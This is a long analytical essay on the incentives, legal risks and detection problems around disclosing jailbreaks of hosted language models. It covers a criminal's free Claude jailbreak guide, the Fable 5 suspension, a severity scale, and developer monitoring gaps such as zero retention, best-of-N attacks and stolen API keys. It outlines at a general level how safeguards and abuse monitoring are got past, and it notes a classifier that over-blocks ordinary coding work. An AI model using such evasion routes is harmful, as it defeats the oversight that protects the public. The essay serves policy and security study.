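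A firm can also time the publication of a jailbreak to suit its own schedule. In March 2025, Cato Networks' *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor* announced the company's annual threat report with the news that a researcher who had never written malware had got ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek to produce a program that steals passwords from Chrome. The announcement described the method in general terms and directed readers to the report for the demonstration.

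These firms need people to believe them, but they already have a company name and customers, so they don't need strangers to run the prompt. Someone like Pliny, by contrast, builds a reputation partly by letting others repeat his results. The firms lose little publicity by keeping the exact wording private. They would lose much more by waiting three months for a patch, because few journalists would still be interested in a GPT-5 jailbreak by November.

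The developer usually learns of the vulnerability, and roughly how the firm exploited it, at about the same time as everyone else. If the developer asks, the firm may share the remaining details. It has no reason to refuse, since a patch won't undo the publicity it has already received.

What the developer learns this way may not be what it most needs to know. Instructions for making a Molotov cocktail would not have won OpenAI's bounty that month, which covered only biological and chemical questions, but a firm that got a model to produce them would still gain plenty from the press coverage.

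### Trim's free lesson

Criminal sellers also use free samples. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal called Trim, whom Cato Networks tracked. On 13 March 2026, Trim opened an account on a cybercrime forum and posted a detailed guide to getting past the safeguards on Claude Opus. (Infosecurity Magazine dates the post to 31 March.) He claimed his income depended on the six methods he described. He wasn't selling anything, and said he was new to the forum and wanted to earn trust by being useful.

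On 21 June Trim came back with a product called AI Pentest Checker. It scans a website for weaknesses, uses Claude Opus 4.8 to help exploit the most serious ones and delivers a report in under ten minutes. He gave the first 50 testers free access and looked for partners who could help him make money from it. Maor calls it a commercial product but gives no price or number of paying customers, so it may not have earned Trim anything by then.

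Trim lives off his methods, but giving six of them away can help him earn buyers' trust. Buyers on a criminal forum have good reason to distrust a new seller. He may be offering a prompt that never worked, and if he disappears with their money, no court will order a refund. A free guide lets them check the seller's skill before they pay, and a fraud with no working methods couldn't write one. Another forum member replied to Trim in technical detail and confirmed that his methods worked, which was probably more persuasive than anything Trim could have said himself.

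Future sales can outweigh the loss from publishing. The finder in the earlier example kept his exploit private because publishing would lose him 180 and earn him a reward of only 100. If the post would also bring him customers worth more than 80, publishing would be the better choice. Trim could also expect to find new methods after developers patched the old ones, which further reduces the loss from giving the old ones away.

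A product also lets a seller earn money from a prompt without handing it over. Trim's customers name a website and receive a report. They don't need to see the instructions he gives Claude, so they can't easily copy or share them, and he can replace any that stop working. Someone who buys a single prompt loses the money if the developer patches it the next day, but with a service the seller has to deal with the patch. This may be why criminals offer subscriptions, such as the one that resells jailbroken access to Grok.

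Trim told his readers that his product used instructions adapted from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Maor considers the leak very serious because he sees the system prompt as the main thing that stops Fable 5 from helping criminals. That is doubtful, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts itself and Fable 5 also relies on training and classifiers. The name of a famous new model may have helped Trim more, as advertising, than the leaked prompt did.

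Anthropic could learn more from Trim's free guide than from an advertisement for his product. Security firms read these forums, and on 21 July, 130 days after the date it gives for the guide, Cato published an account naming several of the methods and explaining how they worked. Maor doesn't say whether Cato had told Anthropic earlier. The same page invites readers to download Cato's 2026 threat report, so material a criminal had used as advertising now also promoted Cato.

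### What a sold jailbreak is worth

In June 2026, 0DIN paid at most $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak, while an unpatched iPhone flaw can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Jailbreaks sell for less partly because the provider of a hosted model can change it for everyone at any time, and partly because buyers have alternatives. Trim advised readers who had no success with Claude to try other companies' models, or to rent a server for $3 an hour and run an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

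Those alternatives limit what a criminal will pay. Suppose he needs 100 hours of work from a model, which would cost him $300 with a rented one. If the rented model is good enough, a jailbreak for Claude is worth at most $300 to him, even if Claude itself is free. If Claude would find weaknesses that the rented model misses, and he expects to make another $2,000 from them, the jailbreak is worth up to $2,300. Jailbreak prices should therefore rise and fall with the lead that the best hosted models have over open ones.

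How long a jailbreak works also affects its price, but publication dates are a poor guide to how long that is. The jailbreak that 0DIN published after 357 days may have stopped working long before, since 0DIN chooses when to publish. A subscriber may keep using a report after the original prompt has stopped working, because a test based on an old attack can still find a chatbot that nobody has updated. But a prompt that no longer works is worthless to a criminal who needs the model's answer, unless he can revive it.

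## How do bans, legal risk and government action change the choice?

Jailbreaking a model usually violates its provider's rules. A finder who posts an exploit may lose their account or be contacted by a lawyer, and a platform may close the forum where jailbreakers meet. Government action became a further risk in June 2026, when the US government responded to a jailbreak with an order that cut off all users' access to the model.

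### Losing an account or a forum

OpenAI banned Pliny's account in 2025 and later reinstated it. A finder with no audience would probably have more trouble getting an account back.

A ban matters much more to a security researcher who uses the same account for paid work than to a hobbyist who can open another account in minutes. Publishing makes a ban more likely, because the company can search its records for the prompt in the post. But someone who uses an exploit privately can also be caught, so the risk of a ban counts against publishing only to the extent that publishing increases it.

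In the earlier example, a finder published an exploit that would have lasted five weeks in private, because publishing lost him 30 and earned him 100. Now suppose his account is worth 800 to him, and the chance of a ban is 12 per cent if he publishes and 2 per cent if he doesn't. The added risk raises his expected loss from publishing by 80, to 110. That is more than the 100 he would earn, so he keeps the exploit private. A finder with a throwaway account would still publish. Bans therefore deter people with valuable accounts, including many of the professionals whose findings would be most useful.

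When a platform closes a forum, the forum's members lose their audience but keep their access to the model. Reddit removed r/ChatGPTJailbreak without warning in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb. The notice cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. Some people speculated that the prompts threatened Reddit's data-sharing deals with AI companies.

At about the same time, Pliny noticed a change in X's terms of service, due to take effect on 15 January 2026. The new terms forbid "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" meant to override safety controls, and X can close the accounts of people who break them. The clause would presumably cover someone who jailbreaks Grok on X. Whether it covers someone who posts about another company's model is less clear, and such posts have continued. Pliny used X to announce his claimed jailbreak of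 Fable 5 nearly five months after the terms took effect.

PiunikaWeb reported that former members of the Reddit forum were filling up Discord servers, and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single company can delete them. The article appeared within hours of the ban and gives no numbers. Most of the 229,000 members probably read prompts without ever posting one, and many may have stopped after the ban.

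Even a partial move to Discord would make jailbreaks harder for developers to find. Anyone, including OpenAI's staff, could read the Reddit forum and find old posts with a search engine. They must find and join a Discord server before they can read it, and Shen and colleagues saw members of such servers asking each other not to spread prompts. Closing a public forum keeps some casual users away from jailbreaks but also pushes committed jailbreakers towards places where secrecy is easier.

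### What the law threatens

A jailbreaker's most obvious legal problem is the contract with the provider. Users accept terms of service when they open an account, and those terms generally forbid them to bypass the safeguards. The provider can close the account without going to court. It could also sue, but it would normally have to show its losses from the breach, which is difficult if, for example, the user only got the model to write rude lyrics.

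Criminal law is less of a threat than many jailbreakers may fear, at least in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the authorisation they have. Congress passed it in 1986 to deal with break-ins, but a jailbreaker usually logs in to his own account and types prompts into the normal interface. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken this law by looking up a number plate in exchange for money, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose.

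By analogy, a customer who may send prompts to a chatbot does not commit a crime just by sending one that the terms forbid. The analogy is weaker if the prompt gives the customer access to something that was closed to them, such as another user's files. The court also left some doubt about limits that exist only in a contract.

Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy protects people who look for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm and who use what they learn mainly to improve security. It does not protect someone who looks for flaws in order to extort money. It also doesn't stop a company from suing or a prosecutor in another country from bringing a case. The policy covers only security flaws, and a prompt that gets a chatbot to write erotica may not count as one.

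Using the answer can be a crime, however the person obtained it. A novelist who gets a model to write password-stealing software has probably only broken the provider's terms. If she runs the program on a stranger's computer, she has committed an ordinary computer crime.

Even a small risk can keep a finder quiet, since a private individual can't easily afford a dispute with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Reporting is especially awkward because the novelist would be telling the developer, under her own name, that she had broken its rules and how.

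A company that offers a safe harbour promises not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. Longpre and colleagues included this protection in their proposals because many companies' promises covered conventional security research but left it unclear whether jailbreaks counted. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, and make limited exceptions to any terms that would forbid it.

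That promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. A finder whose exploit works on five companies' models may have protection from only one of them. The good-faith requirement excludes criminals, and would probably exclude someone who posts a working prompt on launch day. So a safe harbour makes reporting less risky, but not publishing. That should encourage reports from people who were worried about the consequences, but it offers nothing to a finder who mainly wants credit.

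### Fable 5's first four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Shortly afterwards, Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" it by using several AI agents together. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what he said were the model's standing instructions.

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and does not switch off the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. It is plausible that some answers came from another model, because Fable 5 hands sensitive requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and a user could mistake that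 model's answers for Fable 5's.

The two sides also used "jailbreak" differently. Anthropic's spokesperson reserved the word for something that defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with a dangerous activity. Three weeks later, Anthropic was using it for minor cases as well, and Pliny may well have had a jailbreak by that broader definition.

Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 in the same week. They gave it open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when asked to do that instead. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses.

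Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up his researchers' finding on Thursday, 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and also told him he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including other companies' models.

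Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

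Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5.21 pm requiring it to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model. US rules count giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who had set a script to try the model once a minute, lost access at 9.59 pm.

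### Who had Amazon's report first?

The usual practice for security flaws is to tell the affected company privately and give it time to respond before involving anyone else. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", but they give no date. Three days earlier, Kahn (2026) had written in *Fix this code* that it was still unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

Anthropic certainly had a report by Friday evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complains that the government had provided only verbal evidence, but also describes a written report that the company had already checked against other models. Willison copied a version of the statement in which Anthropic had reviewed "the report", but the wording changed after publication, and the later text refers to a report that the company believes was the basis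 of the order. Anthropic apparently could not be sure that this was the document the government had seen.

Anthropic sent the paper to Katie Moussouris and asked for her opinion. She runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris mentions this request before saying that nobody expected an export control, which suggests that she had the paper before the order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) instead reports that Anthropic turned to her after publishing its statement.

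Anthropic probably knew about Amazon's finding before the order, but nobody has established whether it knew before Jassy spoke to Bessent. Even if Amazon reported the jailbreak on the day of the release, Anthropic would have had only two days before the finding reached the Treasury, much less than the 120 days that the Zero Day Initiative gives software companies.

It is also unclear who started the conversation between Amazon and the government. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy raised the subject himself. Amazon would not confirm that it had spoken to officials about the models, and said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. It would be odd for Amazon to want to hurt Anthropic, since GeekWire reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in the company and plans to invest up to $20 billion more.

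Some accounts hold Pliny partly responsible. CyberScoop writes that Amazon's report and another researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 reportedly alarmed the administration. The passage doesn't name the researcher, but Pliny fits the description. The evidence for Amazon's role is much stronger. Anthropic's timeline mentions only Amazon's report, and Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. Sources on both sides also describe the calls from Amazon. Pliny's post may have made officials more willing to believe that the safeguards were weak.

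Officials already had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 more organisations than the 111 on a government-approved list, including a foreign telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. The same jailbreak might have led only to a patch if it had been found in another company's model or at a calmer time.

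### A defect or a useful feature?

Moussouris thought the order was a serious mistake. Programmers need a model that can repair their code, explain why the repair matters and write tests to confirm it works. Amazon's requests succeeded because a defender would make the same requests. She concluded that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence.

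She was well placed to judge, and said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, but Anthropic had chosen her, and other experts could not check her summary against the paper. About 100 security professionals soon signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter shows how much they valued the models, but it adds little evidence about the jailbreak because most of them had not seen the paper either.

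Officials were worried about what the model might give an attacker. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the company was mainly worried about the model's ability to write "proofs of concept", small programs that demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. Security teams use these programs to see what they need to fix, and attackers can build on them. Amazon's report contained only one, which Anthropic later reproduced with other models.

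The administration also objected to Anthropic's attitude. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to "fix the jail break or de-deploy the model", according to Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be sincere. If Anthropic argued that the report was harmless, officials who considered it urgent may have taken that as a refusal.

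Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique almost every time, which partly proves Moussouris wrong, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work, as she had predicted. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks. Moussouris later complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from doing their work.

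The order's legal basis remains doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the government relied on powers never designed for publicly available AI systems. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. But Anthropic complied within hours, and the government lifted the controls before any court ruled on them. A finder therefore cannot assume another order would fail.

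The suspension made it much harder for finders to predict the consequences of a report. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get routine defensive work out of a model, and within days nobody could use the model. One Amazon engineer said colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched". A finder who dislikes or competes with a developer might now see a report to the government as a way to hurt it. There is no evidence that any of the companies that called officials in June had this motive.

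Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, so a private report to the developer may also reach officials. That could reassure a finder who worries that the company will ignore the report. It could also deter one who wants the flaw fixed and the model left online, because that person must now consider how the government might react as well as whether to trust the developer.

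### A scale that depends partly on secrecy

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to grade the jailbreak they were arguing about. Anthropic and other companies are now drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on capability gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. The weaponisation score assumes that the attacker already has the technique.

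The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. People can raise that level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however famous or easy to use it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, it would have helped attackers a great deal. Getting a model to do the same thing today doesn't help them, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

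On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score at or near zero for capability gain, since older and weaker models could do the same work. A scale agreed in advance might therefore have prevented the suspension. Anthropic's own scale also conveniently supports its side of the argument. As every company's models improve, the same help for an attacker will score lower, even if it makes attacks just as damaging as before.

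Publishing a jailbreak can change its rating, because discoverability depends partly on whether the technique is public. If a trusted researcher reports a jailbreak in March and posts it in April, its discoverability score can go from zero to the maximum, though the model hasn't changed. That increase may also raise the jailbreak's level, depending on how close its first total was to the next threshold.

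Rating a public exploit as more severe is reasonable, because strangers can use it. But it may also give people whose reports are ignored a reason to publish. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks, and it promises to start work on countermeasures for the most severe class as soon as it has confirmed the rating. Someone like AIM-Nelson, who claims to have waited 94 days for a proper reply, could make the same exploit count as more urgent by posting it.

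If a developer pays for a jailbreak report on the condition that the finder never discloses it, the jailbreak's discoverability score can stay at zero. That score would be misleading if someone else has already found the jailbreak, and even a trustworthy finder can't stop others from discovering it independently.

The draft is unclear about how to score jailbreaks that are easy to find but kept confidential. Anthropic gives the full score to a technique so easy to find "that it might as well be public". It gives zero to one that takes months of specialist work "and/or" that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A simple rewording that a careful researcher reports privately fits both descriptions, and Amazon's technique was roughly like this. The safer reading is to give such a technique the full score, because other people will soon find it even if the first finder keeps it private.

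Techzine doubts that the scale will become a common standard. It agrees that the Amazon jailbreak was minor at most, but suspects Anthropic of trying to write rules for the whole industry to its own advantage. It also notes that OpenAI was not among the named partners and that Chinese developers have no reason to adopt an American framework. Without wider agreement, someone whose exploit works on several models could get a different rating from each company.

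### The jailbreak Pliny kept back

On 24 July 2026, a little over three weeks after Fable 5 returned, Pliny posted that he had a universal jailbreak but would not release it, citing the risk of "more model bans". This was a change for Pliny, who had made his name by publishing exploits within hours of a launch.

The reason fits Pliny's beliefs, because he wants people to have unrestricted access to models and a suspension removes their access altogether. He also had a recent example to worry about, and some people thought his own post had contributed to it. If officials could react so strongly to a technique that produced routine defensive work, they might react at least as strongly to a working universal jailbreak.

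Fear of losing his own access would not be enough to explain why a finder keeps an exploit private. Suppose a model is worth 20 a week to a finder who would gain 100 by publishing, and that publishing carries a 10 per cent chance of a three-week suspension. His expected loss is 20 × 3 × 0.1 = 6, and even a certain suspension would lose him only 60. On these numbers, he would hold back only if he expected a much longer ban or cared about the other people who would lose the model. Anthropic says that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, so a finder who gives their interests even a little weight has a strong reason to keep the exploit private.

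Pliny may have had other reasons to keep the exploit private. A universal jailbreak of a well-guarded model takes a lot of work to replace, so its finder has good reason to keep using it and to save it for the next model. Pliny may also have wanted to avoid another public argument like the one in June, when he posted examples and Anthropic criticized them in detail. Withholding the exploit would prevent that kind of criticism. It would also hide any shortcomings if the exploit did not work as well as he claimed.

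Fear of bans is a weaker explanation for Pliny's announcement. Officials in June acted on what they had heard about a jailbreak, and a famous hacker's claim to have a universal one might alarm them again. Someone who only wanted to keep models online would have said nothing in public. By posting, Pliny could get credit for breaking the model and for acting responsibly, while keeping the exploit private. His stated reason may be why he withheld the method, but a wish for recognition better explains the announcement.

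He could have made the claim easier to believe without publishing the prompt. A finder can post a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the prompt's text, and reveal the prompt later. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed when the hash was posted. This would establish who was first, but not whether the prompt worked. To show that it worked, the finder would have to let someone trustworthy try it, such as the AI Security Institute, whose staff already test universal jailbreaks. They could confirm the result without releasing the method, but they would probably want to tell the developer.

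## How can a developer discover an exploit that nobody reported?

A developer can sometimes find an unreported exploit because every use of it on a hosted model passes through the provider's servers. When someone uses a private jailbreak on ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI's computers have to process the prompt and write the answer. Secret flaws in ordinary software are harder to notice. A private iPhone exploit runs on the phone, and Apple may never receive any trace of it.

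To find and patch an unreported exploit, a provider such as OpenAI has to keep the conversation in which it was used, and something has to flag that conversation as suspicious. An investigator then has to realise that it contains an exploit the company doesn't already know, and tell someone who can patch it. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no conversation to keep.

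### Keeping the conversation

Programmers usually reach a hosted model through an API, which lets their software send it prompts. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Some business customers have "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the answers. Automated checks still run on their requests, but existing ones judge each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

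Some jailbreaks are hard to spot when each request is checked separately. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 of them have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Anyone who saw all 300 together would recognise the attack, but a system that keeps no record of earlier requests can't connect the refusals to one another or to the answer it eventually fails to block.

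This is one reason Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention with Fable 5. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty accepting the rule. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would let it keep offering zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's policy. Anthropic soon announced something similar in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

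Both systems let software look for patterns across many conversations, but they limit what the developer's staff can learn. OpenAI will receive the category and severity of an alert without the prompt or the answer. Anthropic's customers will be able to store the conversations in their own cloud accounts and will receive the alerts themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no retention.

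A bank that receives such an alert will want to know whether an employee or a thief was using its account. It has little reason to work out how the prompt got past Anthropic's classifier, and privacy rules may limit who it can show the conversation to. Unless the bank shares more, the developer may learn no more than it would from a cropped screenshot on X.

Criminals also use other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used a stolen API key, the password-like code that identifies a customer's software, for about three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* reports that Trim, the criminal who gave away his methods for jailbreaking Claude, said he had bought a grey-market key for $4. Someone who steals a key from a customer with zero retention presumably gets the same privacy.

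Providers soon delete even the conversations they store. Suppose a finder uses an exploit in January and posts a screenshot of the result in March. If the provider deletes conversations after 30 days, the original conversation will be gone by then unless an automated system flagged it at the time.

### Finding one conversation among millions

A developer most needs to find the exploits that got past the classifiers checking conversations as they happen. Running the same classifiers again would not find them, so Anthropic also uses more powerful classifiers offline, after the conversation, to look for potential jailbreaks. These can be slower because no user is waiting. But if Anthropic trained both kinds on similar examples, they may miss the same exploits.

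The offline classifiers also have to be extremely accurate, because new exploits are rare. Suppose a provider handles ten million conversations a day, and 100 of them use an unknown jailbreak. If a classifier catches 90 of the 100 but wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in a thousand, it also produces about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers would have to read more than 100 flagged conversations to find each real jailbreak. At Anthropic, only a small group of approved staff may read business customers' retained conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

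Providers can reduce false alarms by looking for repeated behaviour. According to an OpenAI threat report quoted by Gizmodo, the company focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". This approach won't catch someone like the novelist, who used her exploit only a few times.

### Catching the attacker and missing the exploit

Anthropic's threat intelligence team investigates misuse of Claude. It gets leads from detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, outside intelligence partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. The team studies what each attacker did and how, tries to identify them, bans their accounts and uses the findings to improve the company's defences.

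An investigator can stop an attacker by banning their accounts, even without knowing which part of the prompt got past the safeguards. After discovering one cybercrime operation, Anthropic (2025) banned the accounts, built a classifier for that kind of activity and added a new detection method. The classifier and detection method could catch other criminals who try the same thing, even if they use different jailbreaks. But the original exploit might still work for a different crime.

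Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing cases with enough detail to show the attackers' techniques. It also received about 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans. With so many cases, its staff probably don't study every banned user's prompts closely.

None of these figures is a count of exploits. One attacker may use several jailbreaks, while a hundred others may share one copied from a forum. Some attackers may not need a jailbreak, since their request to test a website for weaknesses can look just like a security professional's.

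Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos models except one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission. The company says that Fable's safeguards greatly reduce its ability to help with harmful cyber tasks, which would explain why it found so little. But it would have found just as little if attackers had a jailbreak that its monitoring missed. Fable 5 was also available for only about two months of the period, so attackers had little time to use it.

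After studying the 832 accounts, Anthropic updated the classifiers built into Claude and expanded its probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity. Getting such findings to the people who can act on them may be harder when customers use Claude through Amazon or Google, because the retained conversations stay on those companies' systems.

### Searching conversations that anyone can read

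Outside researchers have tried to find jailbreaks in collections of real conversations. One of the largest, *WildChat* (2024), contains over a million conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the researchers publish what they wrote. Automated filters rated 10.46 per cent of the users' messages and 6.58 per cent of the chatbots' replies as toxic, higher shares than in the other collections the researchers compared.

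*WildChat* probably contains a lot of casual misuse but few carefully guarded exploits. *Trust No Bot* (2024) points out that free access may have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests. But *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that users had to agree twice to the collection of their conversations, and that the second notice stated plainly that their data might be published. Anyone who wanted an exploit to keep working therefore had good reason not to use it on the service.

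For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers took conversations from *WildChat* and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, in which OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged either the prompt or the answer. They included conversations where only the answer was flagged because the filter sometimes missed prompts whose harmful purpose was well hidden. They read about 200 of the prompts and identified 35 jailbreaking tactics. GPT-4 then separated what each user wanted from the tricks they used to get it in the remaining prompts, and looked for tactics that weren't on the list.

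A developer needs this separation to recognise a new exploit. An investigator who identifies the trick, as well as what the user wanted (malware, for example), can look for the same trick in conversations about other subjects. However, the researchers examined only conversations with a single prompt and a single answer, so they would have missed attacks that take several messages. They also relied on the moderation filter to flag a problem first.

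*JailbreakHunter* (2024) describes a tool for this kind of search. It picks out conversations that contain suspicious words, resemble reported jailbreaks, or include a harmful answer. An analyst then reads how each conversation developed and compares individual prompts with known jailbreaks to see what is new. Searching for resemblance works best for finding variations on old exploits. A completely original exploit would not resemble them and might contain no suspicious words, in which case the tool could find it only by the harmful answer.

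Creo and colleagues' findings about complexity suggest that a developer can't simply flag prompts that look unusually elaborate. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) notes that general moderation filters may miss subtle jailbreaks, and that simply asking a language model whether a prompt is safe is unreliable.

Developers can use the same methods on far more conversations, and they can see which ones came from the same account. Their logs are probably also a better place to look for private exploits, because they include conversations that users never expected anyone to publish.

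### Watching the places where jailbreakers talk

A developer can also look for exploits on the sites where finders discuss them. For *PrompTrend*, Tarek Gasmi and colleagues built software to do this automatically. Between January and May 2025, it checked Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and some security forums every hour. It searched for 127 terms connected with weaknesses in AI models, and a language model then judged whether each matching post was relevant.

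This produced 352 possible jailbreaks, of which the software could read 312. Removing near-duplicates left 198 prompts. The researchers tried each one in 71 altered forms, such as translations and role-play, on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. About 2 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Only 16.9 per cent of the alterations worked more than 2 per cent of the time on models from both companies, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that breaks a competitor's model will also break its own.

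Of the 198 prompts, 85 (42.9 per cent) came from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub and 15 from the security forums. Gasmi and colleagues describe the Discord prompts as "first-seen" there, but they took a snapshot and did not trace how prompts moved between platforms. Their software found those prompts on Discord, but some may have appeared elsewhere earlier. Shen and colleagues' dated posts are better evidence that jailbreaks often reach Discord before prompt-sharing websites.

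The percentages also depend on where the software searched. The Reddit forums that the paper names don't include r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the large forum that Reddit later closed. None of the 198 prompts came from X, though Pliny and others were posting jailbreaks there, so the software may have missed them. The paper also mentions 2,800 unique vulnerabilities that qualified for detailed assessment, which is hard to reconcile with a collection that began with 352 candidates.

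The researchers gave each prompt a risk score out of 100, and the highest was 47. They suggest that the most serious exploits stay in private groups or criminal forums. That is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it, because a third of the score in their initial assessment formula depends on how widely people have adopted the exploit. Even with full marks for harm and sophistication, an exploit that nobody else has adopted would score 66, just below the threshold for high risk. A secret exploit could therefore never count as high risk, even if the researchers had found it.

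Their software read only public channels in English. It had no access to direct messages or invitation-only servers, where the most prolific jailbreaker in Shen and colleagues' data shared his work. A developer's employee could join a private group under a false name, but members of a small group are likely to notice a stranger. Acting on what the employee learns is also risky. If eight people share an exploit on Monday and the developer patches it on Wednesday, they may suspect that one of them is an informer, and whoever finds the next exploit may share it with only four people.

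Security companies watch some of the places where criminals meet, as Cato Networks did when it followed Trim, but what they see is often of little use for a patch. For example, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5, ZeroFox saw a Russian-speaking criminal announce the release on a dark-web forum. The announcement showed that criminals were interested in the model but didn't reveal a way to jailbreak it.

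### Finding the same exploit again

A developer's own testers can discover an exploit independently, without catching anyone using it. Anthropic says it wants to find major jailbreaks with its safety partners' help before malicious people can use them. In the month before Fable 5's release, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic says its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the release and found no universal jailbreak.

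Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak about six weeks after the release. Nobody has independently confirmed his claim, but if the jailbreak worked on Fable 5, one well-known outsider, perhaps with a few collaborators, found something all those testers had missed. Testers can plausibly miss such things because they work to a deadline and their results depend on which tricks they think to try.

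Testers are most likely to rediscover a private exploit when they and its finder start from the same ideas, as the MATS researcher and Pliny seem to have done. Rediscovery is less likely when the finder has an unusual approach or the exploit does something testers aren't looking for. For example, a team that spends months trying to get a model to help with biological weapons probably won't discover a clever way to make it write erotica.

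Automated searches like those of OpenAI and the AI Security Institute can try far more wordings than people can, and can continue long after a person would get bored. But an automated search looks for whatever its designers reward. If they reward only answers about cyberattacks, it may miss a method that works equally well for fraud.

If the testers find a prompt similar to one that somebody is keeping private, the patch may stop both. The private finder then sees that the exploit has stopped working, and the developer may never know that anyone else had it.

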